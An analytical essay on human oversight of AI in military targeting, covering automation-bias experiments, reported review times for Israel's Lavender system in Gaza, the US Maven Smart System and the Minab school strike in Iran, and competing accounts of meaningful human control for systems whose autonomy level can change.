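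*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an early test of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a recommendation that was described as coming from an AI or a human analyst and might be wrong, and they could change their answer. The rate of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% among those with a little more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more trusting of it than none. However, these rates include switches to both correct and wrong answers, so they don't directly measure bias.

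Soldiers may behave differently from civilians. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, cadets switched to the AI's answer about 8% of the time when it was wrong, and civilians about 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI. The raw figures are 3.9% and 9.0%, apparently because they also count the rounds in which the AI was right.

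Kahn and colleagues think military training and exposure to AI may explain the gap, although they say they can't prove it. People weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and the two groups took the test about three years apart.

They also report, much less securely, that both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. But only about half of the advice was correct, so cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. They had got 77% of the practice rounds right, so this is hard to believe unless the figure includes many rounds in which they had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from other reasons for not switching.

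Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, cite research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted 60–80% of automated recommendations even when they were demonstrably wrong. The cadets' switching rate was far lower, perhaps partly because it leaves out everyone who made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its answer.

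The most realistic test suggests that people trust targeting algorithms too little. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the summary of a study that rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. They tended to resist the algorithm's recommendations, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Some of this resistance may not be distrust, since an officer who believed every probability on the screen should still refuse more often when a wrongful strike would do more harm. The result is still reassuring about people who have time to think about a single case, but it is weaker evidence about people who review hundreds in a long shift.

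Advice can also change what people value. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with an adviser, a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The adviser helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. The cadets then chose among five options in an imaginary war, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians (6 million deaths) to the reverse (4 million).

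After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive. When the adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original answer.

Neither recommendation contained new facts, so the advice was changing how much weight the cadets gave each value. The cadets explained their new answers with moral reasons, and hardly any said they had simply followed the adviser. There was no comparison group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds just because they were asked again. The second recommendation was also closer to what many had chosen at first, which probably made it easier to accept.

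Less is known about how senior officers act on AI advice. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what makes them trust AI in strategic decisions, but their answers are a poor substitute for observing whether they accept or reject a recommendation.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

The aircraft tests and the cadet study had people record a view before they saw any advice. So did the two simulated drone-strike experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants sorted ambiguous images into enemies and civilians, received feedback from an AI agent that was secretly random, and could reverse their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. None of these studies included a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much judging first helps. They do show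 that it isn't enough, because wrong advice still swayed some people who had already recorded a view. Recording a first view also lets a supervisor see how often the officer disagreed with the advice and then gave way.

In the Israeli experiments, explanations reduced resistance to the algorithm and led to more thoughtful evaluation of its recommendations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a non-military experiment, compared plain advice with advice split by the type of data behind it, advice with explanations, and advice with both. Splitting the advice can show uncertainty by revealing that the AI's sources disagree. People relied on the AI appropriately in 61.8% of trials with plain advice and 66.9% with both additions. But they improved because they followed the AI more often, and they were no better at telling its good advice from its bad. In a headquarters where the software is usually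 right, explanations could improve the average result while leaving dangerous errors uncorrected.

Simple labels can also affect trust. In the West Point test, cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The label made almost no difference to the young civilians. Responding to such a label is sensible if it is true, but doing so didn't help the cadets because the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right. The label also described the adviser in general, whereas an officer needs to know how uncertain the software is about a particular truck.

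*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested questions designed to make people examine an AI's plan for a piece of writing. People missed the fewest errors with prompts about the plan's assumptions and the most with what-if prompts, and this was the only statistically reliable difference between the groups. The result is relevant to military staffs because they also review AI-written plans. It suggests that the choice of question matters, and that a commander's general order to "think critically" may achieve little.

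The evidence on training is mainly the gap between cadets and civilians and the curve by AI background. Both are consistent with substantial training being helpful. The curve also suggests that a short introductory course could do harm, by moving people who know little about AI and are wary of it to the curve's peak. Neither study trained anyone and measured the change, so a randomised trial would add a lot.

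To reduce bias, a headquarters could mix false recommendations in with the real ones and tell reviewers that some are there, in the hope that they check more carefully. The aircraft tests included deliberately wrong advice only to measure bias, so they don't establish whether this would work. Reviewers might also just learn to recognize the false ones.

### When is deference rational?

If the AI is more accurate than the officer, perhaps the officer should defer, and a low responsibility score is a sign that everything is working. Several of the experiments support this. Douer and Meyer's weaker students would have done better if they had copied the stronger system. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, about two-thirds of the overrides rejected correct advice. The figures also imply that the AI was right about 75% of the time, so a person who always followed it would have done better than any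 of the four groups.

The kind of error matters as well as overall accuracy. The table is based on 1,000 trucks, half of them military, with an AI that is right 95% of the time and an officer who is right 80% of the time, whose errors are independent. The last column weights a wrongful strike as 20 times as bad as a missed one.

| What the officer does | Responsibility score | Wrongful strikes | Missed strikes | Total harm |
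| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always follows the AI | 0 | 25 | 25 | 525 |
| Vetoes any strike they disagree with | 0.40 | 5 | 120 | 220 |
| Always follows their own view | 0.78 | 100 | 100 | 2,100 |

The officer who vetoes makes two and a half times as many errors as the AI alone, but does less than half the harm. Full deference to the AI would do less harm than vetoing only if the two kinds of error were closer in severity. The officer with the highest score does by far the most harm, so simply trying to raise the score would be bad policy.

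The veto works here because the officer's errors are independent of the AI's. The more their errors overlap, the stronger the case for having the officer defer to the AI, or for removing the officer from the decision.

Deferring to the AI also makes sense only if it is more accurate than the officer in the case at hand. Officers usually know only its average accuracy in past cases, which was a poor guide for the Patriot crews of 2003.

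Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also argue that commanders develop judgement by using it, so over the longer term, officers who defer to the AI every day will lose the ability to notice when they shouldn't. The habit of deferring could then be irrational even if each act of deference is rational. This is plausible, and the problem would get worse as the software improves, because officers would get less practice with disagreements. Their proposed remedies include written accounts of a commander's reasoning, staff whose job is to contest the AI, and procedures for working without it. They report no trial of these remedies, and the experiments above are too short to test the objection.

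Douer and Meyer conclude that as machines surpass people, designers will have to choose between letting the machines act alone and limiting what they do. They warn that keeping a person in the loop of a far superior system may satisfy a regulation without affecting the results, and may expose that person to blame for outcomes they barely influenced. The veto example suggests a third option, giving the officer a narrower job than repeating the AI's analysis. An officer who has separate evidence, and who may stop a strike but not add one, can be much less accurate than the machine and still prevent most of its worst mistakes.

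## What happens to human review at wartime speed and volume?

An officer with separate evidence can stop many of an AI's worst mistakes, but only with enough time to look at that evidence. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that US Army leaders hope to use the Maven Smart System to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. The targeting team in the same study had about 20 people. Together they would have about 1,200 minutes of attention in an hour, or 1.2 minutes per decision. Five minutes per decision would take about 83 people.

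Reviewers get even 1.2 minutes per target only if one person handles each target from start to finish. If an analyst, a commander and a lawyer all have to review it, each gets 24 seconds. If one commander has to approve every target, that commander gets 3.6 seconds for each, however many analysts there are.

The 1,000 is a goal, and armies have reported lower rates. Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'* relays a finding from the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, that the Army said AI had helped it identify 55 targets a day on a recent deployment and that better tools could raise this to 5,000. The first day of the Iran campaign, with 1,000 targets, falls between those two figures.

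| Pace | Time per target if one person approves all | Time per target if 20 people share the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55 a day | 26 minutes | 8.7 hours |
| 1,000 a day | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 a day | 17 seconds | 5.8 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds | 1.2 minutes |

These figures assume reviewers work around the clock and do nothing else. At every pace, the final approver runs out of time long before the team does. A headquarters can fix that by letting more officers approve strikes, but then it has let workload determine who has the authority to decide.

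Averages can also make the problem look worse than it is, because many decisions are easy. If 900 of the 1,000 sites are obviously tractors and barns that take 20 seconds each, the team has nine minutes for each of the other 100. But this requires knowing which 100 are hard. If the software does the sorting, its most confident mistakes will be among the sites that get only 20 seconds of review.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

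The best-known figures for review times in a real war come from Israel's campaign in Gaza and were given by unnamed sources. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system that marks people as suspected militants, unlike the older Gospel system, which marks buildings. Common Dreams notes that the reporter, Yuval Abraham, spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets.

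Less is known about how people reviewed the Gospel's output. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* relays an earlier +972 report that the system generates targets "almost automatically". A former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". Neither phrase establishes how long anyone spent reviewing a building as a target.

According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes the article's central passage, which says that officers had sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists and did not have to check thoroughly why it had chosen a person or examine the raw intelligence. One source said staff normally spent about 20 seconds on a target, just to make sure it was a man. They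 did this knowing that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. +972 also reported that the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.

The army did not deny that Lavender exists, according to Nover in *Israel's lethal AI*, but it disputes the part about human involvement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports the army's position that the computer's output is only advisory and humans still make the key decisions. That reply doesn't answer the main charge, because an officer who approves a strike in 20 seconds has also made the decision.

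If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and the reported check that targets were male could catch very few of them. Suppose 1,000 people are marked, 100 of them by mistake, and the only women are 10 of those 100. Removing the women leaves 90 errors among 990 men, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.1%.

The volume doesn't fully explain the haste. Twenty reviewers spending 20 seconds on each name could get through 37,000 names in about ten hours. At five minutes per name, they would need about 19 eight-hour days, which is a long time in a war but feasible for a large army. Strikes on people do create time pressure. A third system, reportedly called Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a marked person came home, often to their family, and nobody could predict when that would be. But reviewers could have checked before the alert whether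 the person was a militant, and used the time after it to find out who else was in the house.

If the account is right, formal authority stayed at level 5 on the ten-step scale throughout, because a human had to approve each strike. But early in the war, the army gave a general permission that reduced the work each approval required. It had also set the value weight in advance by fixing how many civilian deaths were acceptable. The reviewer was left with only a small part of the evidence to judge. In the experiments where Israeli personnel resisted a targeting algorithm, they could consider one case at a time and had no standing permission to skip checks.

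Opinio Juris argues that software removes the context needed for a legal assessment when it turns information into a target profile ready for approval, rather than displaying the information and leaving the assessment to the human. This seems right when the profile is only a name and a score. It's less convincing for all such software, because designers can attach the intercepts and images to a profile and make the officer open them, though this only helps if the officer has more than 20 seconds to review them.

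### The Maven Smart System

Much more is public about Maven, though most of it comes from people who built, sold or commanded it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a single map that combines data from many sources, including 179 at US Central Command in 2024. Image-recognition software puts a yellow box around a possible target. The user selects it, uses time, distance and fuel to compare the aircraft or launchers that could strike it, then orders the strike and watches the result. Language models now help users query the data and look for patterns. An unnamed official estimated that the language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

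Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir, the main contractor, claims that the number doubles every six months, from which CSIS infers about 80,000 users a year later. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it formal approval and its own place in the budget. The Pentagon then requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for 2027. It is also replacing Anthropic's Claude, the language model that Maven has used so far, after the dispute over the company's red lines. Users who have learned when to trust Claude will have to learn this again for its replacement.

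The claim that 20 people can do the work of 2,000 is weaker evidence about war than it sounds, because it comes from a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco explains that these start with simulations and end with live rounds fired at practice targets. They don't include changes such as a school moving into the target area after the last map update. An Army general has since said that the team can take a target through the process in under a minute, according to C4ISRNET.

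Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the corps identified tanks correctly about 84% of the time and Maven's algorithms about 60%, and that the algorithms' accuracy could fall below 30% in snow. CSIS believes that performance has improved dramatically since then. Probasco gives one example of how it might. Because soldiers still looked at enough images themselves, they noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm worse, and they worked with its developers to improve it.

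In principle, Maven gives a reviewer more to check than Lavender reportedly did. Analysts validate the software's labels and can switch between a drone video and a radar image of the same place within the map. Whether they do so depends on time and training. The U.S. Army's article *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* describes plans for a standard eight-hour operator course, which is enough to learn the controls but probably not to learn when the image recognition fails.

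Authority in such a system also depends on how its users arrange the work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that users of this kind of software can redesign the workflow to suit the commander, for example by running steps in parallel that used to be sequential. Suppose a lawyer used to see each target before anyone matched a weapon to it, and now sees it at the same time. A headquarters could make that change in an afternoon without altering any authority level. The lawyer would have the same veto as before, but it would be harder to use with an aircraft already assigned.

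### Operation Epic Fury

The United States used Maven on a very large scale in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. According to CSIS, the first day's pace was ten times what was possible before Maven. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* cites a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that AI helped the military send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in four days. If this count and the first day's 1,000 measure the same thing, the pace fell by about two-thirds after the first day, to roughly one target every four minutes. That would fit a campaign that started with a prepared list and then had to find new targets.

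AI's use in the campaign is therefore well documented, but its role in individual strikes mostly isn't. Admiral Cooper's promise that humans will always make the final decision amounts to a level 5 rule, and there is no public sign that anyone relaxed it. Newswav's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war* mentions an investigation by The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars. The investigation identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi as the first known civilian killed in an American airstrike in which the use of AI has been acknowledged.

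The campaign's worst known mistake came on its first day, 28 February 2026, when a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school, next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base in Minab, southern Iran. Amnesty International USA gives the death toll as 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media give 168 children and 14 adults. In a July letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote that at least 175 people had reportedly died, which would make the strike the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

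Most of what is known about the cause of the Minab school strike comes from unnamed officials. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two who said a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, though President Trump had tried to claim otherwise. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably reflected a common kind of human error in wartime. The error seems to have been an outdated record. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays CNN's reporting that analysts had not been able to update all the target information before the attack. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, while images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school.

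The full investigation has been slow to appear. The Pentagon assigned it to a general from outside Central Command. Egypt Independent reports that lawmakers complained Central Command had held the findings since April. An official told KEYT that the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. On 19 September the Iranian state broadcaster carried Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab school* (2026). The headline is consistent with the earlier leaks, but Press TV has an obvious interest in the story.

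Nobody has confirmed that AI helped select the school. If it did, the software probably repeated what the database contained, and a careful human reading the same entry would also have mistaken the school for a naval base. More time for the final approval would have helped only if the approver had used it to look at a recent image, or if the screen had shown the record's age. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a breach of an attacker's legal duty to take all feasible precautions.

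Checking the records looks feasible for the opening list. If 20 analysts spent ten minutes comparing each of 1,000 targets with a recent image, they would finish in a little over eight hours. The whole target database is presumably far larger, and those who prepared it may not have known which entries the planners would use. An adjustable scheme could deal with this by lowering the system's authority over targets with old evidence. For example, it could bar the system from proposing any target that nobody has checked against an image from the past year. This rule would depend more on a date field than on AI, and it would work even if the approver didn't suspect a problem.

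Witnesses told members of Congress in Washington on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). This appears to be the hearing listed in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, from the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a human rights body in the House of Representatives. The five witnesses listed came from Amnesty, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. Their warning fits both Minab and the Gaza reports. But no serving officer was listed, so the hearing adds little evidence about how long American reviewers spent on a target or what was on their screens.

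### Does faster analysis leave more time for judgement?

The military's answer is that slow analysis was also dangerous. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before such tools people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. An officer who no longer has to gather data could spend the saved hours looking for the school. People also made terrible mistakes without this software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015.

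This is a good argument for giving an existing staff better tools, but the statistic the Pentagon often cites compares a staff of 2,000 in 2003 with a team of 20. If the 2,000 spent 3% of their time on analysis, they did the equivalent of 60 people's full-time work. A team of 20 that does nothing but analysis does a third of that. So if the output is the same, each target gets a third of the human analysis it got in 2003, even if the software has eliminated all the drudgery. The figures are rough and come from different people, and many of the 2,000 weren't analysts. Still, they suggest that a commander who wanted to keep the same amount of analysis per target would need about 60 people, which is 97% fewer than in 2003.

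Commanders can also use the time saved to carry out more strikes. If the number of strikes a day rises tenfold, the error rate per strike has to fall by 90% to keep the daily number of mistaken strikes the same. At an error rate of 1%, 100 strikes a day produce one mistake and 1,000 produce ten. A faster campaign might also be shorter, so its total number of mistaken strikes could stay level or fall. That depends on whether the commander stops at the end of the original target list or keeps adding to it.

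Evidence that AI has reduced civilian harm in practice is hard to find. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but supports this with a description of how the interface works, and its productivity figures concern speed and staffing. A real test would compare the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, or civilian deaths per strike, with and without the software in similar operations. *Targeting at Machine Speed*, from West Point's Modern War Institute, favours AI in targeting but treats it as an open question whether AI can make the army's targeting faster and more reliable while preserving accountability. It also argues that commanders should remain "the final arbiters of lethal force" and calls this human-on-the-loop, although that term usually means the machine can act unless someone objects.

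One office that could collect such evidence is the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine to reduce civilian deaths. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that the Trump administration has tried to close the center but needs Congress to change the law first. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they test it. These reports make it harder to believe the claim that the saved time goes into protecting civilians, because that work needs people too, but they don't prove that the software makes strikes less careful.

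Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 made Agent Network one of the Pentagon's "pace-setting projects". It is meant to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to strikes. Its effect on human review will depend on which steps wait for a person. Stanley has complained that targeting used to run through eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right". Those transfers were slow, but each gave somebody a chance to notice that a detection looked wrong. If five agents work in sequence and each is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain is right only about 90% of the time, and the officer at the end sees one finished proposal. The agents could also compare every target record with recent images overnight, which analysts hadn't finished doing before Minab. That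 check would protect people only if an out-of-date record stopped the chain, even when the commander wanted 1,000 targets that day.

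## What does meaningful human control require when the level can change?

A human check can stop an attack only if the system waits for it, and an adjustable system may have stopped waiting since anyone last looked at its setting. In a hypothetical case, an air-defence cell guards an airbase. Normally the software picks a target and the duty officer must approve each shot. When the software tracks four or more incoming missiles, it switches to a veto setting and fires unless the officer objects within ten seconds. At 02:10 six missiles appear, and by 02:13 the system has shot them all down. The veto setting stays on for another 15 minutes in case a second wave follows. At 02:21 a military transport plane with a dead radio and 11 people on board comes into range, four minutes from the base, and the software labels it a cruise missile. The officer is on the telephone, counting the remaining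 interceptors, and doesn't veto the shot within ten seconds, so the system fires.

Few people would defend the last shot, but those who have tried to define meaningful human control would give different reasons for condemning it, and some would also condemn the six shots before it. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2024) argue in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* that meaningful control can differ from one setting to another, depending on the context and on how capable the available people and machines are. Varying the level is therefore not a problem in itself, but it is hard to say what has to stay true while the level varies.

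### Control over each attack

The oldest account of meaningful human control, which Article 36 gave in 2013, is also one of the strictest. Article 36 proposed a ban on fully autonomous weapons and called for a legal duty on states to ensure human control in every attack, whatever the weapon. This duty goes further than the ban, which would only oblige states to keep certain machines out of use. Article 36 has described the required control as "legal decision-making and deliberative moral reasoning" by people for each individual attack.

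Nobody can deliberate about a missile in ten seconds, so on a plain reading this standard rules out the veto setting even during the raid. But whether it does depends on what counts as one attack. Wood (2026), a critic of the standard at Hamburg University of Technology, points out that in the law of war an attack can be a concerted effort larger than a single strike. One decision to defend the base against the raid could then cover all six interceptions, but not the plane, which arrived eight minutes after the last interception and had nothing to do with the raid.

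Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence scholars, set out more permissive conditions in 2015. People must make an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge that the use is lawful. The weapon must be properly designed and tested, and its users must be trained. These conditions do not require a separate decision about each missile. An officer who recognises a raid and lets a well-tested system deal with it meets all three.

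In the imagined cell, however, the software made the switch at 02:10, so the conscious decision must have been a commander's earlier approval of the switching rule, and that approval concerned missiles. The condition about information also fails, because the officer had only a wrong label on a screen. Testing is the easiest of the three conditions to overlook. The manufacturer may have tested the system against raids and against lone aircraft, but never against a lone aircraft a few minutes after a raid, and an adjustable scheme creates such combinations.

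### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, five years after the phrase "meaningful human control" appeared, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven complained that designers and policymakers still had no detailed theory of it. They offered one with two conditions, tracking and tracing, which Wood quotes and then criticises. Tracking requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, including plain facts such as whether an object is a tank. Tracing requires at least one person to have a proper moral understanding of what the system does, so that someone can answer for it.

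Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons are likely to fail the tracking condition, because they can't follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to everything around them that matters morally. This is a strong objection to letting the system fire at a plane, but it is weaker for missiles, because they have nobody on board and there are fewer moral reasons the system could overlook.

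The theory behind tracking was about weapons, but tracking is also a good test of the switching rule. The cell had a reason to give up approval at 02:10, because an officer couldn't approve six shots in time. By 02:13 that reason had gone, but the hold, a minimum dwell time meant to prevent rapid switching, kept the veto setting in place. A partial fix is to keep that setting only for contacts as fast as the missiles in the raid and go back to approval for everything slower. A slow cruise missile would then need approval too, but if it is four minutes away, the officer has time to give it.

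Tracing fails because no one person knew enough to answer for the result. The engineer who chose the 15-minute hold understood the rule but knew nothing about tonight's flights. The duty officer may have known that a transport plane was due, but not that the hold was still running. Adding people doesn't help unless one of them knows all of this, so a cell that wants to meet the tracing condition could make one named person responsible for knowing which setting is on, why it is on and when it ends.

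### Sharkey's levels and the if-then rules

Noel Sharkey's scale for weapons has five levels. In a slightly modified form, they are:

- **L1:** A human selects the target and starts the attack.
- **L2:** A program suggests several targets and a human chooses among them.
- **L3:** A program selects the target and a human must approve it.
- **L4:** A program selects and attacks the target while a human supervises and can abort.
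- **L5:** A program selects and attacks targets within goals that people set beforehand, with no further human part.

The air-defence cell moves from L3 to L4, roughly levels 5 and 6 on the older ten-step scale. The scale doesn't determine which level is sufficient for which job. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed if-then rules to decide this. The "if" part describes the mission (defensive or offensive, planned or improvised, against people or objects), the location (above all, whether civilians or friendly forces are nearby) and the system (whether it learns, loiters or moves in a swarm). The "then" part gives the required level.

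Their default is L1 or L2, and states could depart from it only by international agreement on a specific exception. These are the main exceptions they would consider:

| Situation | Least human control allowed |
| --- | --- |
| No agreed exception | L2 |
| Planned strike on a target that people have already chosen | L3 |
| People or crewed vehicles, in a place with no civilians, such as the high seas or a desert | L3 |
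| Purely defensive fire at uncrewed objects, such as missiles or shells | L4 |

L5 never provides meaningful human control, except perhaps where the time and area are so narrow that a person is really making every targeting decision. A salvo at one particular line of enemy tanks would qualify, but they would count it as L1.

The rules follow from three jobs that they think humans must always keep. Someone has to catch the machine's failures, since software can make mistakes that no person would. Someone has to be answerable in a criminal court if the attack is a crime. And a moral agent, which a machine is not, has to make any decision about a human life. During the raid only the first job matters much, because the targets are missiles. At 02:21 all three matter, and the cell does none of them. Nobody catches the wrong label, the officer can plead a ten-second window, and nobody decided that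 the 11 people on the plane should die.

On this account, the veto setting is acceptable for the missiles and unacceptable for the plane. But Amoroso and Tamburrini's example of an L4 rule also requires "a sufficiently structured scenario", and the sky over a base where transport planes land at night may not be one. The cell might have to close the airspace before using the veto setting. A more serious problem is that the rule depends on whether the target is crewed, but the cell has only the software's classification to go by, and the software classified the plane as a missile. Patriot crews in 2003 had the same problem. The rule would work better if it depended on things the cell can establish without the classifier, such as whether any friendly flight is due and how long ago the last missile came in.

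The "if" part also omits how busy the officer is and how little time remains, which are the very reasons most adaptive schemes loosen control. Under the if-then rules, an overloaded officer would be a reason to slow down or hold fire, never a reason to let the software do more. Designers of adjustable authority disagree, but the disagreement is easy to miss in missile defence, where the two approaches happen to permit the same thing.

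The default also rules out some strikes that a human approves. Software that offers a commander one target with one weapon attached is at L3, so using it for an improvised strike near civilians would break the default. The reported use of Lavender in Gaza would break it too if each review counts as approving one selected target. But an army could argue that Lavender produced a list from which officers chose, which is L2. If an officer can approve all 20 names on a list and call that choosing, the distinction between L2 and L3 doesn't ensure that the officer thinks about any of them.

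At least one armed force has already applied something like an if-then rule. An early version of the British Brimstone missile always searched for targets by itself, within an area its operator had marked out. That mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that also let a person pick the target with a laser. The missile could then work at either level, and the choice depended on the campaign. The example shows that a military user can find one level unacceptable in one war without giving it up everywhere, though it doesn't show that states would accept a treaty full of such rules, which several military powers have resisted.

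### Scarce time in decision support

All of these accounts began with weapons that fire by themselves. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, extend meaningful human control to decision support, where a human always has final authority but may have no time to exercise it. They distinguish two reasons for this lack of time.

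Time is inherently short in nuclear early warning, since a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that faster detection by AI would leave leaders more of that time, as its supporters hope. Even a very accurate system makes rare mistakes, and a false alarm could start a nuclear war, so people would have to check every alert. Checking is slow because the software can err in unexpected ways and people often can't see how it reached its result. If the software saved four minutes and the extra checking took six, leaders would have two minutes less. These figures are hypothetical, because Amoroso and colleagues offer no measurements. Older sensors needed checking too, so the argument depends on how much extra checking AI requires, which still has to be tested.

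According to the reports from Gaza, commanders caused the shortage. One source in the +972 investigations said that target production had risen from 50 a year to 100 a day, which would be a 730-fold increase if it lasted all year. Another complaint was that superiors judged staff by the number of targets they produced. Software made this pace possible, but people demanded it. Amoroso and colleagues add that individual officers also have an incentive to accept the software's recommendations. An officer who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong takes the blame personally, while one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the software.

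They require that people using decision support be able to judge whether what the software has perceived is true, form a considered view of what it recommends, foresee the probable effects of acting on the recommendation, and filter its advice. To achieve this, they propose interfaces that slow the user down where the stakes are high, a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training that makes users sceptical as well as skilled. They report no trials of these measures. The requirement is more useful than the proposed measures, because an inspector could take one approval and ask whether the officer was able to do each of the four things.

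During the night, the cause of the air-defence cell's time shortage changes. Between 02:10 and 02:13, the approaching missiles limit the time available to decide. At 02:21, the unidentified contact is four minutes away. Even allowing for an interceptor's flight time, the officer could have had a minute or two to call the control tower, but the leftover setting alone cut this to ten seconds.

A central argument in Human Rights Watch's briefing for United Nations talks in June 2026 is that an armed force shouldn't be able to "manufacture the very time pressure that it then invokes" to excuse skipping precautions. One of its examples is Project ASGARD, a British prototype presented at a 2025 exercise in Estonia as able to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes and so help double the army's lethality. Human Rights Watch wants meaningful human control to cover speed and scale, so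 that both stay within users' cognitive capacities. It also wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on any AI system until they can guarantee this and several other conditions.

The army might answer that the enemy forced the pace because its launchers move every few minutes. Sometimes that will be true, so the distinction between inherent and induced shortage works best for a single decision, where an investigator can compare the time the officer had with the time the situation allowed. The cognitive limit is also clear in extreme cases, since 3.6 seconds per target is clearly too short for deliberation. But Human Rights Watch gives no figure for the limit, and a rested specialist with a good display will have a higher limit than a tired generalist.

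The briefing covers decision support and leaves autonomous weapons to a separate campaign for a treaty, so it doesn't address adjustable systems that switch between the two. The air-defence cell is using decision support at 02:09 and an autonomous weapon at 02:11. Any rule that applies to only one of these would start or stop applying between those times, possibly without anyone on duty noticing.

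### The NATO research group

NATO's Science and Technology Organization treats control as an engineering problem in *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, released in January 2026 after about four years of work by a research group. The report distinguishes control in real time from control beforehand, and control by one person from control by several. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026), the group concluded that meaningful human control is part of a whole system of people, organisations and machines, and needs attention from design to retirement. The report lists 17 possible methods for securing it, from design practices to training, and presents a "holistic bowtie model" of how methods at different levels interact. Nordic Defence Sector adds that the group sees no universal solution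 and wants the people affected to be involved from the early stages of development.

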